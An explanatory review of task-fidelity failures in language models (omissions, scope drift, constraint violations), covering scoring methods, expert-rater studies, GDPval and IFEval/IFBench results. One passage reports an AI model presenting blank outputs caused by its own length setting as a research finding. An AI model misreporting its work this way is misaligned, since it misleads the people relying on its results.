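# Task fidelity failures in language models: partial answers, scope drift and violated constraints

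## What counts as doing what was asked

*Task fidelity* is the degree to which a language model's answer does everything the request asks and stays within the request's limits. It is separate from accuracy, because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still skip a question or break a limit.

In an invented example, a town councillor gives a model the public library's annual report and writes: "Using only this report, tell me how many visits the library had in 2025, why visits dropped over the summer, and what it would cost to open on Sundays. Stay under 120 words, and don't recommend anything."

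The model's answer reads: "The library had 84,200 visits in 2025. Visits dropped sharply over the summer, from 8,100 in May to 4,900 in August, with the steepest decline among under-16s, and had climbed back to 7,600 by October. The council should consider expanding the summer reading scheme for that age group."

Every figure there is correct and comes from the annual report, and the prose is fine. But the councillor isn't told the cause of the summer drop (three weeks of roof repairs) or the cost of Sunday opening (£31,000 a year), both of which are in the report.

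### From a request to its requirements

To score this answer, someone first has to split the request into *requirements*, which are single things it asks for or forbids, each small enough for a grader to mark as met or not met. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes scoring checklists automatically, sorts requirements into things the user explicitly asked for, format and length, prohibitions, and intermediate steps the user wanted to see (such as "show your work"). Each item carries one obligation, so a request to "include the tradeoffs and a recommendation" contains two requirements. The councillor's message contains six: three questions to answer, a limit on sources, a limit on length and a ban.

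*DIALEVAL* (2026), another automatic scoring method, adds that meeting one requirement should not automatically meet another, since a grader would then count the same success twice. The opposite danger is inventing requirements. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) describes a method that ties every requirement to the user's own words and to a scope (which people, items, period and units) and discards whatever those words do not support. A requirement the user never implied leads to needless hedging, narrowing or reformatting. The scope also marks the boundary of the task. The councillor asked about visits and Sunday opening at one library, so a paragraph on e-book lending would fall outside it, however interesting it was.

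Some requirements go unstated because any competent reader would assume them. *Rubricon* deliberately leaves these out, which is defensible because graders may disagree about what common sense demands. In *DOLOMITES*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked 266 experts in 25 fields to describe writing tasks from their own jobs as if teaching a novice, and collected 519 tasks. The form had a space for extra notes, and some of the notes contain unspoken requirements of this kind. For one biology task, writing the protocol for a toxicity test, the note said that the protocol must include at least a paragraph on how to treat the data. A biologist who asked a colleague for such a protocol might not mention that paragraph, but would still send back a protocol that lacked it. The same protocol would pass a checklist built only from the words of the request, so scores from such checklists are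 probably a little too high.

### Partial answers, scope drift and constraint violations

A *partial answer* (or omission) leaves out part of what the user asked for. The library answer is partial because it never mentions the cost of Sunday opening.

*Scope drift* means answering a different question, or adding or changing things that the request did not cover. The councillor asked why visits dropped, and the model wrote about how far they dropped and among whom. The drift is easy to miss because the sentence is on the right subject and full of numbers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a scientist asked how diffractive optics (components that steer light by diffraction) are made and got an account of their properties and uses. The scientist remarked that most of it was true, "but none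 of it is how they're made."

A *constraint violation* breaks a limit the user stated, such as a length, a format, a source or a prohibition. Here, the closing advice about the reading scheme is a violation because the councillor had ruled out recommendations. Without that ban, it would have been scope drift, an unrequested extra. The categories can overlap. A redirected answer, for example, leaves the original question open, so it could also be called an omission. A sensible grader counts each missed requirement once and doesn't worry much about the label.

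A model makes a *silent change* when it alters something the user specified without saying so, for instance by pricing Saturday opening when the user asked about Sunday. This term overlaps with the other terms in this section.

These failures are different from factual errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate the two by sorting answers into four groups: correct and complete, correct but incomplete, incorrect but complete, and incorrect and incomplete. The library answer is correct but incomplete. A version that covered all three questions in sixty words and gave no advice, but got the visitor total wrong, would be complete but incorrect. Fixing a wrong total requires checking the source, while fixing a missing cost requires rereading the request to notice that it asked for one.

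A model that refuses the whole task has not done it, but the user can see that immediately. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of systems that search the web on a user's behalf, gives a score of zero to both unexplained refusals and irrelevant answers.

In *honest withholding*, the answer covers what it can and admits what it leaves out, as in "I cannot answer the third part." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining ones. How to score such an answer depends on the reason for the gap. If the annual report contained no Sunday figure, then "the report gives no cost for Sunday opening" would be the only faithful reply the source limit allows, and it ought to count as meeting the requirement. If the figure is on page nine, the requirement stays unmet,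 though the councillor at least knows to look for it.

### Two ways to count

The *per-requirement rate* is the share of individual requirements that answers meet. The *all-requirements rate* is the share of answers that meet all their requirements. The count for the library answer follows.

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visits in 2025 | Yes | 84,200 |
| Cause of the summer drop | No | Size of the drop given instead |
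| Cost of Sunday opening | No | Missing |
| Only the annual report as a source | Yes | All figures come from it |
| Under 120 words | Yes | About 50 words |
| No recommendations | No | Advises expanding the reading scheme |

The answer met three of the six requirements, so the per-requirement rate is 50%. The all-requirements rate is 0%, because the only answer in the sample failed at least one requirement.

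Over many answers the difference depends on how the failures fall. Take ten answers to requests like this one, sixty requirements in all, and suppose the model misses ten of them. The per-requirement rate is 50/60, or 83%, whatever happens. If each answer contains exactly one miss, no answer is fully right and the all-requirements rate is 0%. If the misses all sit in two very bad answers, the other eight are perfect and the rate is 80%. If misses strike independently, each requirement succeeding with probability 5/6, the chance of getting all six is (5/6)⁶, about 33%. (The same arithmetic is why success falls as constraints multiply.)

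Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used instructions that a short program can check to measure how often models followed each instruction and how often they followed every instruction in a prompt. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed 83.57% of the individual instructions but followed all of them on only 76.89% of the prompts. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07%. The gaps are modest partly because the prompts started out with only one to three such instructions each. Both models are now outdated, but researchers still use the two rates. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports them for this test and a harder successor.

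Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. A councillor who needs all three facts for a meeting cares about the all-requirements rate. A developer comparing two versions of a model may want the per-requirement rate, since it shows progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. However, the per-requirement rate depends on how the grader divides the request. If the grader splits "number of visits in 2025" into "gives a number" and "gives it for 2025", the same library answer rises from three out of six to four out of seven, or 57%. The all-requirements rate stays at zero however the request is divided, as long as nothing is left out.

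Graders also have to decide how to score a requirement that an answer only partly meets. *DailyReport* allows half marks. In its example, a user asks for the year's top ten films with their directors, and an answer that lists all ten films but leaves out some directors scores 0.5. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that judge other models' answers, instructs graders to mark a constraint "Not Followed" if there is any omission or error. The same film list would get no credit under that rule, so a reader comparing percentages between studies has to know which rule each one used.

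### Older versions of the same idea

The philosopher Paul Grice worked out much of this for human conversation in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. A separate maxim, quality, covers truth. A partial answer violates the first half of quantity, an unrequested extra violates the second half, and a redirected answer violates relation. No maxim covers explicit limits, because Grice was describing what people expect without having to say it.

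Grice was mainly interested in what listeners infer. Because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, they read meaning into what the speaker leaves out. A councillor who sees no Sunday figure may reasonably conclude that the annual report doesn't contain one. The answer would then have created a false belief without containing a false sentence, which is the best reason to treat an unannounced omission as worse than an announced one.

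*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an early set of labels for language model outputs. Contractors rated each output from 1 to 7 and then answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Hallucination, meaning made-up information, had its own label. InstructGPT did better than its predecessor GPT-3 on all three. About a quarter of the prompts that the team used to train its model of rater preferences contained explicit constraints.

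The labels had no category for partial answers or unrequested additions. A rater who noticed a skipped question could only lower the overall score or mark the whole instruction as failed. The written guidance did cover some additions, with an instruction to prefer outputs that don't ramble or assume context the user never gave.

The same paper describes the basic training recipe. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. Trainers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT). Next, raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have since added rewards for answers that a program or a checklist can verify, and *Rubricon* produces its checklists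 for both training and evaluation. Much of this training rewards fidelity only indirectly. Predicting text is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, and raters rank whole answers, so a polished answer with something missing can still come first.

### Hard cases

The councillor's request was clear, but many are not. Raters marked 7.9% of the InstructGPT test prompts as having unclear intent, and they were guessing at what strangers meant. A vague request may have several faithful answers. OpenAI gives the example of someone asking about popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. The recommended reply answers for New York and says so, so the user can correct it. In another case, a scientist asked how interview and survey findings fit together, and the answer was based on a looser reading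 of the question than the scientist had meant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues accepted it because that reading was reasonable. A model fails when it chooses an unreasonable reading, or when it chooses among reasonable ones without saying so and the choice matters.

Some requests contain conflicting instructions. Zhou and colleagues noticed that combining instructions at random could produce a prompt asking for about five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and they filtered such prompts out. Requests from real users aren't filtered this way. A user's instructions can also conflict with the standing instructions of the company that built the product. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's solution of giving each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own rules outrank those of the developer who builds the product, and the developer's outrank the user's. If a developer has set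 up a maths tutor to give hints and never full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem, a hint follows the developer's instructions but only partially answers the student's request. The grader has to decide whose instructions count before a fidelity score is meaningful.

Requests are hardest to follow when their wording doesn't match their purpose. For example, people forget a "not" or name the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to favour outputs that answer the question the user meant to ask. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following". Users themselves disagree about how literally to read an instruction. OpenAI does set one firm limit, for tasks that transform a text. If a model is asked to add type annotations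 to code that seems to contain a bug, it should add them and leave the bug alone. In a chat it should also point out the bug, but not if the developer asked for only the code.

Suppose, in the councillor's request, that the library's year ran from April 2025 to March 2026, so no total for the calendar year existed. An answer that gives the April-to-March total and labels it as such departs from the wording of the request but serves its purpose. If the answer instead presents that total as the figure for "2025", it has changed the request silently and borders on factual error, and the councillor will probably repeat the wrong year at the meeting.

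## What expert raters find when they read the answers

Anyone who rereads the councillor's request can see that the library answer omits Sunday opening, but only someone who has read the annual report knows that the model could also have attributed the summer drop to roof repairs. In technical subjects, the person with the necessary background knowledge is usually an expert. Experts notice failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist, though their reviews are slow and cover small samples.

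### Answers about the raters' own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who drew up the grid of correct and complete answers, had scientists judge answers about papers those scientists had written.

In the first phase, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers, which covered aeroacoustics (noise from moving air) and non-destructive evaluation (testing materials without damaging them). A question-answering system answered the questions, and the scientists wrote feedback on the answers. They and a developer who specialised in language technology then labelled every line of that feedback with the error it described. This gave 49 labels, which the whole team reduced to 20 error patterns in seven categories. Incomplete answers form one category and misread questions another. Unrequested material is split between two categories, with superfluous content under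 incorrect answers and verbosity under formatting.

Ten more scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the scheme. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions and thought aloud while reading the replies for the first time. They started the session without a list of errors to look for, then worked through an inventory of 34 questions built from the scheme.

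All ten experts found some form of incompleteness without being prompted. The table shows how many experts raised each of several problems in each part of the session.

| Problem | Unprompted | With the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Lacked details | 8 | 1 |
| Superfluous content | 8 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 8 | 0 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
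| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Made-up citation details | 1 | 8 |

These figures count experts, not answers. An expert who found one missing main point in twelve replies counts the same as one who found ten, so the table can't give an error rate.

Long answers can still omit the main point. If eight of ten experts complained of a missed main point and eight complained of verbosity, at least six complained of both. In the first phase, one scientist asked for a paper's main technical proposition and got its justification and impact as well. "I didn't ask for that," the scientist said. Another asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach. The reply discussed computational efficiency but didn't mention that the number of data combinations grows exponentially, which was the paper's central point and the cause of the other difficulties.

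Smaller gaps could also spoil an answer. One question asked how the researchers had characterised their microphones before using them. The system correctly listed four measurements, including sensitivity and noise floor, but left out the sound level and frequency for the sensitivity test and the environment for the noise test. On the grid, this answer is correct but incomplete. The experts thought the list was misleading without those conditions, because the results depend on them.

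Redirected answers were rarer. The scientist who asked how diffractive optics are made got their properties and uses, and said, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Another expert asked for the results of an experiment and got an accurate account of its design goals. Only one expert raised this kind of failure unprompted, while two raised it when they had the inventory. Redirection may be uncommon, or experts may overlook it when an answer is fluent, true and on the right subject, even if they wrote both the question and the paper.

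Misread questions were common, and some came from gaps in the model's knowledge of the field. One expert asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation". The system engages only in a crash, which is by definition not nominal operation, but the reply treated the two as compatible. A reader who didn't know the term would have had no reason to question the reply.

The experts liked it when the system acknowledged that it couldn't answer. One praised it for saying that it couldn't read the figures instead of guessing at numbers. But some of its replies wrongly claimed that information was missing. When asked about the microphone architecture that a team had developed, the system replied that the paper did not explicitly state it, although the paper's purpose was to explain that architecture. In another case it replied that the paper gave no specific numerical results, when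 they were in a table on page 8. A reader without the paper can't tell these replies from the honest ones.

The system was weak by current standards. The researchers ran Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, on their own machines, and a search step gave it about 60 sentences from the papers. Some omissions occurred because the search step left out the relevant sentence. A current model can take in several whole papers at once. Newer systems probably make the same types of error, since people still ask questions with parts that a model can skip or misread, but there's no good reason to expect the same frequencies.

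### Advice with the warning left out

Omissions can be more serious in advice about personal safety, because the missing part may be what keeps someone from harm. A scientist who isn't given a calibration detail loses some time.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbot answers for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor and harass them. The researchers collected questions from published interviews, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

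Two researchers assessed 268 answers, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the others. For every question, they first agreed on a few authoritative sources, such as guidance from organisations that support survivors. They then rated each answer as completely, partially or minimally complete against those sources, and rated accuracy and safety separately. On an initial set of 30 answers that both researchers rated, their agreement on completeness was substantial for such an open-ended judgement, with a kappa of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

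The expert raters judged 86% of the answers imperfect, meaning that they fell short on at least one of completeness, accuracy and safety. Aimee's answers were incomplete in 88% of cases. The two specialist chatbots did no better than the general models. None of the four declined a question, and most answers covered at least part of what the researchers were looking for, so users couldn't see most of the failures at a glance.

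The same omissions recurred across answers. The researchers noted 49 times that an answer failed to mention that spyware can survive a factory reset, and 33 times that it did not explain how to use a backup correctly. Ruth's advice to one person trying to remove tracking software included "Perform a factory reset after creating a backup." The researchers also noted 80 missing warnings that changing a device or account could lead the abuser to escalate, and 88 missing warnings about alerting the abuser.

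Only some of these omissions are failures to do what was asked. The researchers defined completeness as including all the information needed to address the question adequately, which can be more than the question asks for. Someone who asks how to find spyware has not asked whether removing it will provoke a partner. However, in the prompt they gave GPT-4o, the researchers asked for technical solutions "that prioritize my safety", so an answer that doesn't mention this risk falls short of the request as written. They also noted 47 times that an answer left out the tip that financial apps can help reveal whether someone has removed a phone's built-in restrictions. This is less clearly a failure to do what was asked, because a good adviser might well mention it but few users would say they had asked for it. The 86% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the models skipped part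 of a request.

The test was also narrow. It gave each model a single message and no chance to ask a follow-up question, and it excluded models that reason at length before answering. Those models may well include more of the warnings.

### Why experts notice what is missing

A reader who suspects a sentence is false can look it up, but an omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reader can find it only by comparing the answer with something else. Who can do this depends on what the answer has to be compared with.

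Any patient reader can tell from the request alone that a model has skipped one of three explicit questions. To notice that it has left out the conditions of a sensitivity test, the reader needs the source. To notice that it has left out the risk of escalation, the reader needs to know what a good answer to that sort of question normally contains. Experts already know much of this, so they expect contents that a newcomer wouldn't know to look for. One of the ten scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would not know that the system had ignored an important section of it.

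That argument is persuasive, but the direct evidence is thin. Neither study gave the same answers to experts and lay readers and asked both to find the gaps. The closest comparison is between the scientists and the developer in the first phase. Of the 49 labels, the two sides shared 20, the scientists alone used 15 and the developer alone used 14. In one case, the system described the trial run of a microphone array but omitted the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. The developer's labels were "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist also recognised an error in the sequence of tests. But the developer was labelling feedback that the scientist had already written, so we can't tell from this case whether the developer would have spotted the gap alone.

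Experience can sometimes stand in for professional training. Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 people who weren't security experts but had lived through this sort of abuse, mainly to find out whether they could act on the advice. Some called the answers "overwhelmingly long". Some also objected that the advice didn't account for possible escalation, one of the omissions the researchers had flagged most often.

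Only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the system's citations were real. Many more found fabricated details when they answered the inventory's questions about citations (eight experts in the study's table, but five in its text). So even specialists benefit from a list of questions, at least about things they don't usually doubt. The scientists also found the 34 questions tiring, which limits how many answers anyone could check this way.

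The raters also differed in taste, with some wanting full technical detail and others calling the same level of detail verbose. A few reconsidered how they had worded their questions, and one suspected that an unexpected answer came "in part because of the way I asked it." A careful expert is better at judging whether something is missing than whether its absence matters to everyone.

### Whole pieces of work

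The failures look somewhat different when the user wants a finished document instead of a reply. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models with working professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property sales. The researchers published 220 of the tasks. Each has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable that typically took an experienced professional several hours to produce. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to draw up a quote for a customer. The model gets a spreadsheet of prices and has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

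Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

The raters explained their choices in writing, and the team grouped these explanations to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting and had the fewest losses on instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently gave partial answers, promising a file but not supplying it. They also ignored the reference data or used the wrong file format. GPT-5's formatting faults were largely about appearance, such as black squares scattered through a PDF.

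This ranking of reasons for losses is only a rough guide to how often each fault occurred. The team gave each loss at most one label, and left the label blank when the rater's reasoning was unclear. A report that omits a requested table and also gets a total wrong therefore appears under only one of the two faults. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated had the black squares, and a rater who saw them may not have mentioned a missing paragraph. Deliverables that beat the human's could also have left something out, but the ranking doesn't include them.

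GPT-5 sometimes lost a comparison even though it had done the task. Other experts reviewed its losing deliverables, and in about 23% of these ratings, they thought the model's work was better than the human's. In about 29%, they rated the work as bad or worse, including roughly 3% in which they called it catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong). In the remainder, close to half, they found it usable but weaker than the professional's version. Raters in the main comparison agreed with each other 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so individual taste could still affect many verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons reduces this effect, but the verdict on any one deliverable is shaky.

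Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the raters made their comparisons. A rater could have judged as a paying customer would, or on surface impressions. The Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, at least told its raters to think like a reasonable client. This matters especially for omissions, because a polished document can make a good first impression even when a section is missing.

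The tasks are also better specified than most office work. The model gets everything it needs, and nothing else, in one message. Patwardhan and colleagues tested vaguer requests by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how the final document should look. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Most people write requests less carefully than the GDPval experts did, so the original results probably overstate how well models handle everyday requests.

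### A prompt that told the model to check

Many of GPT-5's formatting faults were obvious, so the team tried to remove them by prompting. They wrote a long general instruction that could accompany any task. It told the model to turn each page or slide into an image and look at it, respect any page limit and submit no extra files. The model also had to summarise what the user had asked it to deliver, match each instruction to the part of the work that addressed it, and mention any part of the task it could not do.

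GPT-5 visually inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Five points is a decent gain for some extra wording, but it's weak evidence that checking prevents omissions. The prompt combined the matching step with a lot of advice about fonts, images and punctuation, and the measured improvements were mostly visual. The team also let the model fetch web pages and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. They would have had to test the matching step alone to find out whether it had any effect. The 64% is also striking, because the model was now looking at nearly everything it made and still submitted badly formatted slides most of the time.

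### What newer models still miss

The models in the original comparison are now well out of date. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham. As models win more often, the reasons for their losses cover a smaller share of their work. A checklist is then more informative because it also records omissions in good deliverables.

In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), researchers at Tencent and Fudan University used GDPval's official checklists to see what improved when they trained a model on thousands of simulated office tasks. They left out 19 GDPval tasks that involved audio, video or other media and sorted the criteria for the remaining 201 tasks into five kinds. The table gives the share of criteria that an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, met before and after this training.

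| Kind of criterion | Share of all criteria | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | 86.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Numerical claims | 5.9% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Visual and layout quality | 4.2% | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning and argument | 2.2% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Reconciling sources | 1.2% | 86.4% | 92.2% |

The model did worst on numbers, and the training helped most with appearance. But nearly seven in eight criteria concern content, so content accounts for about 85% of misses both before and after training. In GPT-5's losses, formatting ranked first. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast, and the method surely explains another part. A rater with one main complaint names the fault that stands out, while a checklist gives a missing paragraph the same weight as an ugly chart.

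"Content coverage" is a broad heading that probably includes some content that was present but wrong. The percentages are also calculated per criterion, and the 201 tasks have 8,915 criteria, or about 44 each. A model that meets 83% of them will therefore rarely produce a deliverable with nothing missing.

Stronger models do better on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 91.0 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1. If every criterion carried equal weight, a typical piece of work would still fail to meet about four of them. These scores come from checklists, not from professionals comparing deliverables, so they aren't comparable to the 74%.

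Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used human graders to test models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they would use for a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items on average. It adds that a manager would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

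Some of the failures were failures of fidelity. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style, but when asked for a graphic, it produced a chart with too much information to read easily. The examples amounted to a specification, and the model added material that they gave it every reason to leave out. In other cases, the model did what Epoch asked but did it badly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those blanks as a finding about the models it was testing. The missing 35% includes both kinds of failure, so it overstates how much of the request the models failed to address.

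The choice of tasks also lowers the score. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Leaving out tasks that models can already do makes them look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. On the remaining tasks, the models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement.

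A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

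## Tests that a program can score

Expert review is slow, and two experts can disagree about the same answer. A program can check some requirements quickly and consistently, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Researchers call these *verifiable constraints* and have built many tests from them.

Programs are also stricter than the main alternative, having one language model mark another's answers. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and a program mark answers to prompts with ten constraints each. GPT-4o marked 65.7% of the answers as meeting every constraint, compared with 21.3% for the program.

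### Writing the checks

Zhou and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023 with Instruction-Following Evaluation (IFEval), which has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint. If a prompt bans commas, IFEval's scoring program fails any answer that contains one. If the prompt sets a maximum length, the program counts the words. If the whole output has to be in JSON, a format for passing data between programs, the program tries to read it as JSON and fails the answer if it gets an error.

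The researchers wrote the prompts by attaching random constraints to simple tasks, having a model reword the results and then editing them by hand. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to give a name, a location and a year and to "Use less than 487 words."

Even simple checks can go wrong. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text break the exact match, so the program fails an answer that a person would pass. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the program also checks the answer after removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, and passes it if any version meets the requirement. This can pass an answer that should fail, because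 one that is slightly too long may fit the limit once its first line is gone. For GPT-4, the loose score raised the share of answers that met every requirement by only 2.4 percentage points.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval soon became too easy. By mid-2025 many models scored above 80%, including very small ones with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models might have become good at following constraints in general, or only at following the 25 in IFEval. Developers could train for the test, since the list was public and the checks were easy to run. Nvidia's technical report on its Nemotron-4 model describes making training data from IFEval's constraints.

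Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second test, IFBench, to find out. It has 58 new kinds of constraint, which the team added to unreleased requests from real users. One constraint is that no two consecutive words may start with the same letter, so the program compares the first letter of each word with that of the next. Another requires a given keyword to appear in a specific position, such as the fourth word of the second sentence. A third requires twice as many statements as questions.

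Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted, learning the familiar constraints and not the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the new constraints were also chosen to be difficult. Using only words whose lengths are prime numbers is harder than avoiding commas, however a model was trained. Rewording the old prompts is a fairer test, since the difficulty stays about the same. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment of this kind, in which a model got credit for an IFEval task only if it also solved several close variants of it. Scores dropped by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by up to 61.8% for others.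 Some of that drop comes from the scoring rule, because a model that makes occasional random slips is more likely to fail when it has to succeed several times. Still, slips alone can't easily explain a drop of 61.8%. The models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on one range of length limits also did worse on limits outside that range. Overfitting probably explains a good part of the gap.

Newer models do much better on IFBench. In May, Ai2 (2026), which made the test, published scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Grok 4.3 with 81.3%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored 54.3% to 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. All four companies have released newer models since.

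Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis plausibly attributes the mismatch to laboratories training heavily for coding and tool use, since improvements there rarely carry over to this sort of instruction. The scores may also partly reflect how a model handles a constraint that would spoil the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models differ in whether they prioritise the task or the constraint, and the score measures only whether the constraint was met.

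Results depend heavily on which models and tasks a researcher includes. In a broader test, *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) gave 20 prompts to 256 models on one day in October 2025 and accepted only exact matches. The average pass rate was 43.7%, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The average gives an obscure community model the same weight as a flagship that millions of people use, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user gets. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so a single lucky answer could raise its score by five percentage points.

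Models passed 66.9% of the tests that specified an exact output, but only 12.0% of those that asked for several changes to a piece of text in sequence. Seven of the 256 models passed the hardest of these. A model that gets such a sequence wrong may have understood the request but lacked the skill to carry it out, and exact-match tests can't distinguish this from misunderstanding the request.

### Why long lists go wrong

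IFBench never sets more than two constraints at once. A detailed brief can easily set ten or more, so small failure rates on each constraint add up.

If a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95 and ten requirements, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With *p* = 0.99 and a hundred requirements, it is about 0.37. To get 95% of its answers completely right with a hundred requirements, a model must meet each one with probability 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995, which allows one miss in roughly 2,000 requirements.

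Real requirements vary in difficulty, so the chance of meeting them all is the product of their separate probabilities. Putting the average probability into the formula instead gives too high a figure. For example, nine requirements at 0.99 and one at 0.50 average 0.941, and 0.941¹⁰ is 54%. The true product is 46%, because half the answers fail the one hard requirement.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, and it can err in either direction when they are not. It underestimates the share of perfect answers when misses cluster, as when one slip, such as writing five sentences instead of six, breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet, as when a list of compulsory words pushes an answer over its length limit, and then fewer answers are perfect than the formula predicts. Even if misses are independent, *p* may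 fall as the list of requirements grows.

In "Curse of Instructions", Harada and colleagues proposed predicting how often a model meets every requirement in a prompt by multiplying its success rates on the individual requirements. Their later paper, *When Instructions Multiply*, tests this rule on IFEval tasks with one to ten compatible constraints. When the researchers measured each constraint's success rate on its own, the prediction for ten constraints was wrong by 34 percentage points on average. When they measured the rates inside the ten-constraint prompts, it was wrong by only 2. So the misses were close to independent, but each constraint was harder to meet when combined with the others.

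In an extreme example from one coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the others required a software licence notice, a solid block of text, so the rules may have conflicted.

This makes the formula less useful, because a researcher has to run the long prompt to find the right rates, and can then just count the perfect answers. Harada and colleagues found a better shortcut by fitting a curve to the results for up to nine constraints. The curve's prediction for ten was off by 3 points.

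Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models, with 36 kinds of constraint and up to 12 at a time. On average across the models, the share of individual constraints met when given *k* constraints was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), so each extra constraint cut it by about 8%. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Within each model, the misses were again nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints.

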